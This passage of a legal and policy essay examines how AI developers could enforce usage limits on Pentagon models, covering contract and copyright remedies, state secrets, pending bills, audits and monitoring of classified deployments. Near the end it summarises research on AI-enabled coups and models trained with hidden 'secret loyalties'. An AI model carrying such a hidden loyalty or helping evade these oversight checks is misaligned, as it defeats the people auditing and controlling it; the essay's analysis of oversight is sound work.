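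Bitmanagement also erred by insisting on payment for every copy and never offering the court an alternative figure based on use. The trial judge liked the argument that having the program on so many machines was a convenience worth paying for, but the company had not put a price on that convenience. A better-prepared supplier might have won more, though probably nowhere near $86 million. The case took more than eight years (Wilson, *4 Lessons For Contractors From The Bitmanagement Saga*, 2025).

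### Monitoring turned off for security

The Federal Circuit's *4DD Holdings, LLC v. United States* (2026) is closer to the situation on a classified network. In 2013 the Pentagon licensed TETRA, a program for sharing medical records with the Department of Veterans Affairs. The license covered 64 processor cores and 50 users and allowed one backup copy. TETRA had built-in tools for detecting unauthorized copying, but turning them on would have created a security risk on the government's networks, so the government monitored its own compliance.

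A government contractor made thousands of unauthorized copies of 4DD's software. When 4DD complained, the government agreed to pay about $1.7 million for 168 extra cores. The trial court later found that the government had exceeded its license by 290,334 cores. During the payment negotiations, an official had ordered the deletion of every copy at a government test center, which 4DD learned only through its lawsuit. The court ordered the government to pay about $1.1 million in sanctions for destroying evidence.

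4DD claimed more than $5 billion and won $12.7 million. In July 2026 the appeals court set aside part of that award and sent the case back because it found two errors. The trial judge had based damages on an imagined negotiation in 2013, but wrongly assumed that the negotiators knew the government would later cancel the project. He had also included $150,000 based on the penalty for willful infringement, although the government doesn't have to pay punitive damages. Correcting the first error could raise the award, but the law firm Wiley warns that the government is often well placed to win these imagined negotiations (*Federal Circuit Vacates $12.7M Software Infringement Award Against Government*, 2026). 4DD has asked the full court to reconsider (Lyskawa, *Contractor Seeks Redo After Fed. Circ. Vacates $12.7M Award*, 2026).

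Both companies at least had copies to count. Misuse of an AI model may involve no extra copies at all.

### When a broken term is copyright infringement

The general rule, set out in the 2021 ruling, is that an owner who licenses a work normally gives up the right to sue the licensee for copyright infringement, and can sue only for breach of contract if the licensee breaks a promise. Courts presume that a license term is a promise, and treat it as a condition only if the parties clearly meant the permission to depend on it. A licensee who ignores a condition has no permission, so the copying can be infringement.

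A term that the Pentagon "shall not" use a model for domestic surveillance would probably be a promise. To create a condition, the developer could write that the license does not cover domestic surveillance and that permission ends if the Pentagon uses the model for it. Google's reported "should not" may be neither a promise nor a condition.

Even a clear condition might not help an AI developer much. Infringement requires an act that copyright law reserves to the owner, such as copying, but an analyst who types a forbidden request is using a model the Pentagon already has. Running the model loads it into the computer's working memory, which some courts have treated as copying. However, the trial court in 4DD's case valued the copies in memory at zero. It is also unsettled whether copyright protects a model's weights, because an automated training process sets them. A breach of contract claim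 avoids both problems.

### Why the usual remedy is money

The United States can be sued only where Congress has allowed it. For copyright infringement, section 1498(b) of Title 28 of the US Code allows only a suit in the Court of Federal Claims for the owner's "reasonable and entire compensation". The Tucker Act lets the same court hear contract claims against the government, but the court generally can't order an agency to comply with a contract.

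A developer might ask an ordinary federal trial court for an injunction. These courts can issue orders against agencies, but they usually decline if the claim is essentially about a contract, even if the company labels it otherwise. Anthropic obtained its injunction because it relied on the Constitution and federal statutes. The court could therefore block the penalties for Anthropic's refusal of the Pentagon's terms, but a request to enforce the two red lines would have been a contract claim.

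Section 1498 resembles the government's power to take private land and pay for it. In its 2025 ruling, the Federal Circuit repeated an earlier description of government infringement as essentially "a compulsory, non-exclusive license". This arrangement makes sense for a graphics program, because the Navy gets the tool it needs and the owner gets paid, but it suits a red line badly, because the developer wants to prevent the use no matter how much the government would pay.

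Suing a contractor for infringement would not get around this. In February 2026 the Federal Circuit upheld immunity from a patent claim for AeroVironment, which had built a Mars helicopter for NASA (Knobbe Martens, 2026). The patent owner's remedy for such work is a money claim against the United States. The copyright provision protects contractors similarly.

A developer that sells through another company may still have a claim against that company under their contract. If Palantir had promised Anthropic that it would enforce the usage policy and then failed to, Anthropic could sue Palantir in an ordinary court, which might even order Palantir to comply. But Anthropic would be suing the partner that brought it military customers.

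A company that sells through an intermediary may still have a claim against the government. Bitmanagement sold through a reseller, and Morrison Foerster points out that the court found an implied license even though the company had no direct contract with the Navy. Emails between the company and the Navy were specific enough to show an agreement. An AI developer would need similar evidence that it dealt directly with an official who had authority to make the agreement.

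### What a court would pay for harm to other people

Damages are based on the supplier's loss. If a government analyst breaches the license by using a model to list people at two demonstrations, the harm falls on those people. The developer may have lost nothing, and might have earned money from the request. It could claim for customers or employees who left in disgust, but it would have to prove that they left because of the breach, and nobody would leave for that reason until the breach became public.

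If the developer could prove infringement, the court might again imagine a negotiation. This method assumes a willing seller, so the court would look for a price even though the developer would never have sold permission to track demonstrators. At ordinary rates, an analyst's work on one file might cost a few dollars. The developer could instead ask for the Copyright Act's minimum of $750 for each work infringed, though a model might count as only one work.

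The government could also argue that the surveillance clause was not meant to provide for money damages. In *Higbie v. United States* (2015), the Federal Circuit rejected a federal employee's claim that an agency had broken a promise to keep a mediation confidential, because the agreement did not contemplate money damages. A commercial license is different because the parties exchange money for rights, and courts normally presume that breaking such a contract can lead to damages. Still, the developer would be safer if the contract expressly provided for damages for breach of the clause.

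The license could also set damages for a breach in advance. A court would enforce the amount if it was a reasonable estimate of the loss and not a penalty. But the developer's financial loss would be small, so the enforceable amount would be small too. Setting damages for mass surveillance would also look like offering to allow it for a fee.

The demonstrators could not easily enforce the contract themselves. They would have to show that the developer and the Pentagon intended to benefit them directly, and a clause protecting "U.S. persons" might not be enough. They could bring a constitutional claim, and a court might order the government to stop, but they would first have to show that the government had tracked them. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), the Supreme Court rejected a challenge to foreign surveillance because the plaintiffs could not show that the government was about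 to intercept their own communications.

### The duty to keep working during a dispute

A contractor that believes the Pentagon has broken an ordinary contract usually can't stop work during the dispute, as Trope explains in *When Deft Hands Are Needed*, although a supplier to a commercial customer often can. Section 7103(g) of Title 41 of the U.S. Code lets federal agencies require contractors to keep working during a dispute. Pentagon contracts under the usual procurement rules must include the standard clause, which requires the contractor to "proceed diligently with performance" until the dispute is finally resolved.

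The basic clause covers disputes "arising under" the contract. A stronger version also covers disputes "relating to" it, which makes it harder to argue that a breach by the government falls outside the clause. A developer could still claim that a very serious breach released it from its duties. If the developer stopped work and a judge later rejected that claim, it would be in default.

Stopping work can also hurt a company's future sales. Pentagon officials rate contractors at least once a year, and other officials consult those ratings when awarding new contracts. The public can't obtain the ratings under the Freedom of Information Act. Trope thinks Google probably had no right to cancel Project Maven in 2018 and would have damaged its rating by trying. Google let the contract expire instead and later won other defense work.

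A developer could therefore know that analysts were breaking its terms and still have to support the model they were using. If the contract required updates, withholding one would be risky too.

### What changes under an other transaction agreement

The July 2025 awards were prototype other transaction agreements, as The Decoder reported. Standard procurement rules don't apply to these agreements, so a developer has no duty to keep working unless its agreement includes one. The parties can also negotiate a right to suspend one user, a procedure for disputed uses, or a license that expires unless both sides renew it.

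This freedom helps a developer only if it has bargaining power, since the Pentagon can ask for the usual clause or something stricter. OpenAI's blacked-out section on "System Oversight" may deal with some of this.

Under an ordinary procurement contract, the Contract Disputes Act lets a company ask the contracting officer to interpret a disputed term and then take the question to the Court of Federal Claims without asking for money. A declaration that the contract forbids sorting Americans' phone locations could be more useful to a developer than damages. But the Act probably does not cover other transaction agreements, so a developer that signs one may give up this option. The Tucker Act probably allows damages claims under these agreements, but there is little case law on breaches. A developer could ask for a clause that sends disagreements about the red lines to an arbitrator with a security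 clearance.

### When secrecy ends a case

The oldest rule bars lawsuits over contracts whose existence is secret. William Lloyd's estate claimed that President Lincoln had hired him in 1861 to spy on the Confederacy for $200 a month, but that he had been paid only his expenses. In *Totten v. United States* (1876), the Supreme Court dismissed the claim, reasoning that both sides must have expected such an arrangement to stay secret forever. It applied the same rule in *Tenet v. Doe* (2005) to a couple who said the CIA had promised them lifelong support for spying during the Cold War.

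Neither case should block a suit over the main AI agreements, because the Pentagon has announced those agreements. But if an intelligence agency placed a secret order under a public contract, or made a separate agreement that it refused to acknowledge, the cases might prevent the developer from suing over that work.

*General Dynamics v. United States* (2011) is the more likely obstacle. The Navy had hired General Dynamics and McDonnell Douglas to build the A-12, a carrier-based stealth aircraft. It ended the contract in 1991 because of delays and demanded about $1.35 billion back. The companies blamed the delays on the Navy, which they said had withheld what it knew about stealth technology. The courts found that they could not examine this defense without exposing military secrets. The Supreme Court left both sides where they had been when the lawsuit began, so the companies kept the $1.35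 billion but could not collect the further $1.2 billion they wanted.

The contract in that case was public, as the AI agreements are. Suppose the Pentagon said that the analyst's file came from a foreign intelligence investigation, and that explaining why it contained Americans' phones would expose a source. If the court needed that explanation to decide whether the tracking was "deliberate", the developer would probably get nothing.

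Secrecy would not end every case. The head of the department must formally claim the state secrets privilege, and a court should first consider whether it can exclude the secret evidence and decide the case on the rest. The Supreme Court called the outcome in *General Dynamics* a last resort. A claim that the Pentagon ran a model on too many servers might require only a count of the servers. A claim about a red line would be harder to separate from the secrets, because it depends on what the analyst was doing and why.

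The ruling also favors the side that acts before going to court. A developer that had already stopped the service and kept its fees would benefit from leaving the parties where they were, but one that kept supplying the model and sued for damages would recover nothing.

### From an alert to a lawsuit

Suppose a developer's direct agreement with the Pentagon contains OpenAI's March wording against "deliberate tracking" of Americans. The analyst uploads the file of phone locations, and a classifier on the secret network flags the request.

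On Claude Gov, the developer would never see the alert. If this contract instead let one of the developer's cleared engineers read the flags, the engineer would see phone numbers, overnight addresses and two demonstrations, but not where the file came from or why the analyst wanted the list. Even a chief executive may lack basic facts about military use. The Intercept reported that when Bloomberg asked Amodei whether Anthropic's tools had played a part in an airstrike that killed Iranian schoolchildren, he said he did not know.

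The engineer tells a cleared manager, and a cleared lawyer sends notice to the Pentagon official in charge of the agreement. This might be enough, because the analyst's supervisor may not have known about the request and may forbid it. But the Pentagon could reply that the tracking was incidental to a foreign investigation and that the engineer has no need to know more. The developer would then be unable to check either its own suspicion or the Pentagon's denial.

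**Suspension.** The most sensible step would be to block this analyst, or this type of task, until someone had investigated. The developer would need a contractual right to do so, and either its own staff operating the service or a cloud host willing to act. In its February post, OpenAI mentioned only termination. A developer that suspended service without a clear right could itself be in breach of contract, and after the D.C. Circuit's September ruling it would also risk exclusion from the supply chain.

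The chief executive would have to decide whether one file justified ending the whole agreement, perhaps without being able to tell the directors why. Termination would not erase the installed copy either. According to The Intercept, the Wall Street Journal reported in March that US Central Command had used Claude in the bombing of Iran despite Hegseth's ban. This did not necessarily breach his order, which allowed up to six months for the changeover, but it shows that a model can remain useful after the relationship has collapsed. If the Pentagon kept running a model after its license ended, the developer's remedy would again be money.

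The developer could sue for breach because it signed the agreement. A developer that had sold only through an intermediary might not be able to. The developer would have six years to bring a contract claim, but it could recover for copyright infringement only if the infringement occurred in the three years before it sued. It could not recover for earlier infringement that the Pentagon had kept secret. Most of the evidence would be in the Pentagon's logs. If the developer got past the secrecy rules and won, it would still have to show a loss, and by then the model might be long out of date.

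### Whether leverage matters more than a lawsuit

An executive could reasonably reply that no developer would rely on a lawsuit. The Pentagon wants better models every few months, so a developer that can leave or withhold its next model has more influence than one with a good legal claim. The Pentagon needed more than half a year to replace Claude, and a threat to leave during that time would have worried it far more than a $750 bill.

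I think this reply is mostly right about the remedy but underestimates the contract.

If a developer withholds an update or leaves the contract without a right to do so in its agreement, the Pentagon can treat that as a default. A clear ban on the use, a right to suspend it and a right to see the flags would all strengthen the developer's position in a negotiation, even if the dispute never reached court. These terms matter more now that the Pentagon has several suppliers, which weakens a developer's threat to leave.

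A license that expires every six months would help more than a larger claim for damages, because the developer could decline to renew it without proving a breach in court. The developer could enforce the expiry date with a software key, much as Bitmanagement once controlled each installation. The Pentagon would probably object that this was an off switch, and the objection would be reasonable if the key could fail during an operation. A published expiry date with a long notice period would reduce that danger, but it would also give the Pentagon time to install a competitor's model.

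Unlike leverage, lawsuits can force the government to produce evidence, which is how 4DD learned about the deleted copies. If the evidence were on a secret network, however, the government could ask the court to keep it out of the case.

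## Proposals for review from outside the company

Jessica Tillipman, who teaches government procurement law at George Washington University, argues that procurement contracts are a poor way to govern military AI. The public has no say in a contract between an agency and a supplier, and often can't read it. The contract binds only those two parties, and they can change it whenever they both agree. OpenAI and the Pentagon, for example, rewrote their surveillance terms within three days, and the new wording doesn't restrict Google's or xAI's models.

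Her criticism applies to both sides of the Anthropic dispute, because a company that writes red lines into a contract and an agency that insists on removing them are both making public policy in private.

The best defense of contracts is that Congress has not yet put anything in their place. They would still matter if Congress set the limits, because even a reviewer with a clearance must have a need to know, and that depends on what work the contract covers. Each agreement would probably still have to provide for the reviewers' access.

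### Limits set by statute

Senator Elissa Slotkin introduced the AI Guardrails Act in March 2026. According to her office's *AI Guardrails Act 1 Pager* (2026), the bill would prohibit three Pentagon uses of AI: nuclear launches, domestic mass surveillance, and killing with autonomous weapons "without appropriate levels of human judgment and supervision" (as quoted by Responsible Statecraft).

Unlike a company's red line, a statute would cover every supplier's model, even an open model that Pentagon engineers had modified. It would also narrow every all-lawful-uses clause without renegotiation, because a banned use would no longer be lawful. A safety researcher could report such a use as a violation of law, which would support a much stronger claim to whistleblower protection than reporting a breach of a usage policy.

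The law's wording would determine whether it stopped the analyst who wants to use phone location data to list demonstrators. Responsible Statecraft describes Slotkin's bill as banning the use of AI to spy on people or groups in the United States without a legal reason. The analyst could reply that the office bought the data legally. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's Secure and Accountable Military AI Act is stricter. It would prohibit using AI for "person-based analysis or tracking" of Americans inside the country, with narrow exceptions, according to her office (2026). That seems to cover the analyst's request. But no other lawmaker had joined the bill when Gillibrand announced it in June, according to Defense One's *New bill aims to regulate military uses of AI* (2026), and she planned to offer parts of it as amendments to the annual defense authorization act.

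That act is the most likely way for any of these limits to become law. The Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft for fiscal 2027 on June 10. According to Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the draft would require that operators be able to supervise an autonomous weapon, intervene and shut it down. It would also require the Pentagon to keep records of the data and logic behind the choice of targets, and it would bar AI from any part in a decision to launch a nuclear weapon.

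The Senate draft would ban using AI to monitor, track, profile or target individuals in the United States, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026). The Arms Control Association calls these surveillance protections less specific than those in other Democratic senators' bills, so the exceptions may matter a great deal.

The Senate draft would also set up a repository of system failures, unintended behavior and near misses. The House bill has a program for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities, according to MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*. The Pentagon could learn a lot about unreliable models from both, but neither seems designed to catch an analyst who uses a model to list demonstrators, because a model that lists them correctly has not malfunctioned.

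As of December 2, 2026, none of these limits was law. The House passed its defense bill on July 22. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, complained in *Senate NDAA Draft Strengthens Human Oversight of Autonomous Weapons* that the House draft had not strengthened human control of autonomous weapons. The Senate never debated its version, because a July 14 vote to begin debate fell short, 50–46. Democrats objected to the bill's cost and to military action against Iran. Staff from the two chambers have been negotiating a compromise since September, according to The Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026), which said the act would probably pass but mentioned a possible veto. The talks were near their end in early December, when Common Dreams' *House Progressives Renew Push to Strip US-Israeli Military Integration From NDAA* reported that leaders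 might attach the act to a government funding bill.

Separate bills such as Slotkin's and Gillibrand's will expire when a new Congress convenes in January. Their sponsors can reintroduce them in the new Congress, where Democrats will control both chambers, but President Trump can still veto any bill that passes.

The Pentagon's main worry about fixed rules is speed. Emil Michael, its technology chief, told a Senate subcommittee in May that the directive on autonomous weapons "absolutely needs updating" and that such policies would change more often than before. In The Cipher Brief's *AI, Autonomous Weapons, and the Pentagon's $55 Billion Bet on Future War*, he gives the example of an interceptor in space that might have to hit a hypersonic missile within 90 seconds of its launch. Axios reported that ARI wants Congress to adopt a "five-second rule" so that people have time to consider an AI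 weapon's proposed action. Losing five of those 90 seconds would be a significant delay, and the same delay could do more harm against a swarm of drones.

But Congress passes a defense authorization act every year, so it could correct a bad rule fairly soon. Pentagon policy is easy to change, which is also the reason for wanting a statute. OpenAI's limit on autonomous weapons applies only where law, regulation or department policy requires human control, and Michael is in effect promising that the policy will keep changing. The speed argument also doesn't apply to the analyst, who can wait a day for a lawyer.

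The Pentagon also says the limits are unnecessary. Its spokesman, Sean Parnell, said in a statement carried by Newswav that the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, "which is illegal", or in autonomous weapons without human involvement. If so, a ban would barely restrict it. But analyzing purchased data is often legal, so the Pentagon may not count it as mass surveillance.

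Two other bills would let officials stop a model. The FRONTIER Act would let the commerce secretary suspend the deployment of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, and would require independent audits of developers. The AI Kill Switch Act would require companies to keep a technical means of shutting down their systems, and would let the homeland security secretary order them to use it. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes both bills but does not address whether they would cover classified systems. If the AI Kill Switch Act did cover them, it would require the capability that the Pentagon accused Anthropic of having. Neither emergency power would do much to stop the analyst's request, because it is not a catastrophe as the bills use the term.

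### Showing the contracts to Congress

To learn what the Pentagon has promised its suppliers, a member of Congress would have to start with the contracts. In her July letter, Senator Warren requested the eight classified agreements and any changes proposed during the negotiations. Some of her questions closely relate to the analyst's file. She asked whether the Pentagon buys commercial location data, whether it uses or plans to use AI to analyze it, and whether the contracts allow incidental surveillance. She also asked how the department compares the accuracy of different suppliers' models.

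Warren wanted unclassified answers as far as practicable, but the Pentagon doesn't appear to have answered publicly. Her March 23 letter had not produced the contract details either.

A committee can issue a subpoena, and Congress can withhold money from a program or forbid a use, whereas a letter from one senator is not binding. The change of majority in January therefore matters more than another letter would. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats and outside groups plan to examine federal agencies' use of AI surveillance tools. The administration could still resist a subpoena for months.

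Members of Congress and cleared staff can read a contract in a secure room, so they can review it without making it public. The Pentagon could object that a contract listing what a model will refuse to do would help an enemy. This is a reasonable argument against publishing some technical safeguards, but it is hard to see what an enemy would gain from learning that a model may not track Americans.

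One provision in this year's defense bills would make the Pentagon report other transaction agreements publicly, the way it reports ordinary contracts, according to *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA* (Field, 2026). That would help outsiders find out that an agreement exists and roughly what it costs, but public contract reports don't normally include usage terms.

Even the full text of the contract would show only what the Pentagon is allowed to do. Toh and Ayoub (2026) write in *The Business of Military AI* that basic facts about which systems the Pentagon is adopting, and how well they work, are often hidden from Congress. The military's inventories of its AI are also secret. To learn how an analyst actually used a model, Congress would need someone to examine the records of use.

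### Inspectors general

The Pentagon's inspector general is well placed to review classified use of the models. The office has staff with security clearances, a right to the department's records, and the power to subpoena documents from contractors. Anthropic can't read the risk scores from Claude Gov's monitor, but government auditors could start with a sample of the highest scores and read the prompts behind them. If the location request was in the sample, they could ask who approved it and why.

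An audit like this would happen after an operation, so it wouldn't delay the operation or prevent the first misuse. The inspector general could report to Hegseth and Congress and recommend a change, but could not order the analyst to stop. The developer would learn only what the Pentagon was willing to release.

The Pentagon inspector general's independence is also limited. Section 408 of Title 5 of the US Code lets the defense secretary block an audit that needs access to operational plans or intelligence matters if the secretary considers this necessary for national security. The president can also dismiss an inspector general, as Trump did with the Pentagon's in January 2025. Still, a secretary who blocks an audit must explain the decision to congressional committees, whereas nobody has to tell Congress when a company executive asks about a secret operation and gets no answer.

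Toh and Ayoub doubt that even the Pentagon has the data it needs to monitor military AI systems, because many of them are proprietary. Auditors need logs, so a contract or a statute would have to require someone to keep them.

Uncleared safety staff could contribute to outside review without seeing classified information. They could write test requests based on invented data, such as a made-up file of phone locations, and instructions for scoring the answers. The inspector general's staff could run the tests on the classified copy of the model and release only the overall results. The safety team would then learn whether the installed model still refused what it was trained to refuse, without learning what analysts were asking it.

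### Outside auditors with clearances

An outside auditor could do this work more regularly. It would need its own facility clearance and a contract that made the review part of its job, so that its staff had a need to know. A developer can't request clearances for independent reviewers, so the Pentagon would probably have to sponsor the auditor. Alternatively, Congress could give the job to its own investigators at the Government Accountability Office.

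If such an auditor found the analyst's list of demonstrators, it could tell the analyst's superiors, the inspector general and perhaps a cleared executive at the developer. The developer's uncleared directors could receive a short unclassified finding, for example that the Pentagon had broken a contract term and not corrected the problem. This would be far more useful to a board than a chief executive's unexplained recommendation to leave the contract. The auditor could stop the use only if the contract allowed it to suspend an account, and the Pentagon would surely resist giving an outsider that power.

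An auditor that depends on the Pentagon for clearances, access and its fee has strong reasons not to upset the Pentagon. Congress could reduce this pressure by paying the auditor directly, appointing it for a fixed term, and requiring it to send its findings to the armed services and intelligence committees. Some conflict of interest would remain, but financial auditors face a similar one, and companies' accounts are still more reliable when audited.

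An agency can weaken its own reviewers. For example, the Senate draft would have the Pentagon's operational testing office check that autonomous and AI systems work in realistic conditions against an adaptive enemy, but the administration's latest budget request would cut the office's funding by two-thirds, according to the Arms Control Association. ARI proposes that Congress verify AI systems before the Pentagon awards a contract, when refusing is easiest. However, Congress has few people who could do this, and a model could be out of date by the time they finished.

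### The working group and the steering committee

The Pentagon's planned working group with AI developers and cloud companies could discuss a category of use before any analyst tried it, but it probably couldn't block that use. Its members would presumably see what the Pentagon chose to show them and report back to their own organizations. The group doesn't appear to have published any findings.

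A group made up of a customer and its suppliers is unlikely to criticize either severely, and no member would represent the people in the location file. But the group could make it normal to ask questions. When an Anthropic executive asked about an operation, the Pentagon treated the question as a sign of risk. The Pentagon would find that harder to do if several suppliers asked the question together at a meeting it had arranged for that purpose.

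In the fiscal 2026 defense act, Congress also created an AI Futures Steering Committee of senior officials inside the Pentagon to write policy on evaluating and governing advanced AI, according to LawAI's summary. The act calls for a standard way to assess the models the department already uses. The bill text quoted by DefenseScoop (2025) directs the committee toward systems more advanced than any that existed then. The committee could set a rule for location data that Pentagon staff would have to follow, but it probably won't read individual requests because its job is to make policy. The Pentagon would still be making the rule, using the model and deciding whether it had complied.

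### Embedded evaluators and the White House accord

In his September 2026 essay about slowing AI development, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei committed Anthropic to admitting embedded evaluators, who are outside experts working inside the company. Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same, according to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026).

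Neither company appears to have extended the promise to classified use, and Anthropic would struggle to do so. Anthropic sees nothing on a Pentagon network, so an evaluator inside the company would see nothing there either. OpenAI says it will run classifiers on the classified deployment, so an evaluator at OpenAI might have something to review, but only with a clearance and a need to know.

The evaluators could be more useful before delivery. If their access included models for government customers, they could compare such a model with the commercial version and report which refusals the developer had removed. The Pentagon might classify some of the results, but an outsider would still have checked the model while the developer could change it.

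The White House accord of September 29 covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). It is voluntary and not enforceable in court. NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) lists the signatories as Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The list does not include Microsoft, Amazon or Oracle, which supply much of the computing for classified work.

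The reported terms don't mention classified networks. An external auditor without clearances could see no more there than the safety team, and a board committee would be subject to the rules on excluded directors. Trump said he would appoint someone to oversee the accord, so the overseer and the Pentagon would answer to the same president.

An auditor could still learn from unclassified records who approved a government customer's exception to the usage policy, whether the safety team saw the contract first, and how many safety staff hold clearances. Companies have published almost none of this information, and the Pentagon would have little reason to classify it.

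### Limits built into the model

Some researchers would build the check into the model itself. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) note in *AI-Enabled Coups* that people who seize power have always needed many others to cooperate, and that soldiers and officials sometimes refuse. Replacing those people with AI systems could remove this protection, especially if the systems were loyal to one leader.

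"AI-Enabled Coups" proposes that developers train models not to assist a coup and put the same rule in their terms for government customers. Independent groups would test whether the models follow the rule and inspect them for secret loyalties, meaning hidden training that makes a model serve a particular person. Governments would buy military AI from several suppliers, and no single person would control enough of it to take power. But with several suppliers, a government could respond to one model's refusal by trying another, so all the models would need to refuse the same requests.

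In *Law-Following AI* (2025), O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues propose more broadly that developers design AI agents to refuse to break the law, even when their users order them to. They contrast such agents with "AI henchmen", which would break the law for their users if they could get away with it. They consider this refusal most important where AI does the government's work, because the government has so much power over people.

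A model's refusals of unlawful tasks need no clearance, take effect before any harm occurs, and work on an air-gapped network. The developer wouldn't learn of them, but the software around the model could send a record to the analyst's superiors or the inspector general. The Pentagon would also find it awkward to object, because it has asked for models that perform every lawful task, and a law-following model would do that. A developer could defend training a model to follow the law against a charge of "manipulation" more easily than it could defend refusals based on its own red lines.

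A law-following model might well carry out the location request, which may be legal. It also can't check what the analyst tells it, and an analyst could falsely claim to have a warrant or leave out that the phones belong to Americans. Where the law is unsettled, whoever trains the model has to choose an interpretation, so a company would again be setting public policy, in a form harder to read than a contract.

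A developer could limit refusals to clear violations and have the model refer doubtful cases to a military lawyer. Pentagon lawyers and congressional staff could review the test cases in advance, so that the company wouldn't be interpreting the law alone. Referral would add delay, which is tolerable for an intelligence file but perhaps not for missile defense. Pentagon engineers could still train the refusals out of an open model unless Congress prohibited it.

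The idea would work best with a statute. If Congress passed Gillibrand's ban on tracking Americans, a law-following model from any supplier should refuse to list the demonstrators. Models already installed on secret networks would have no information about the new law until the Pentagon or its cloud operator updated them.
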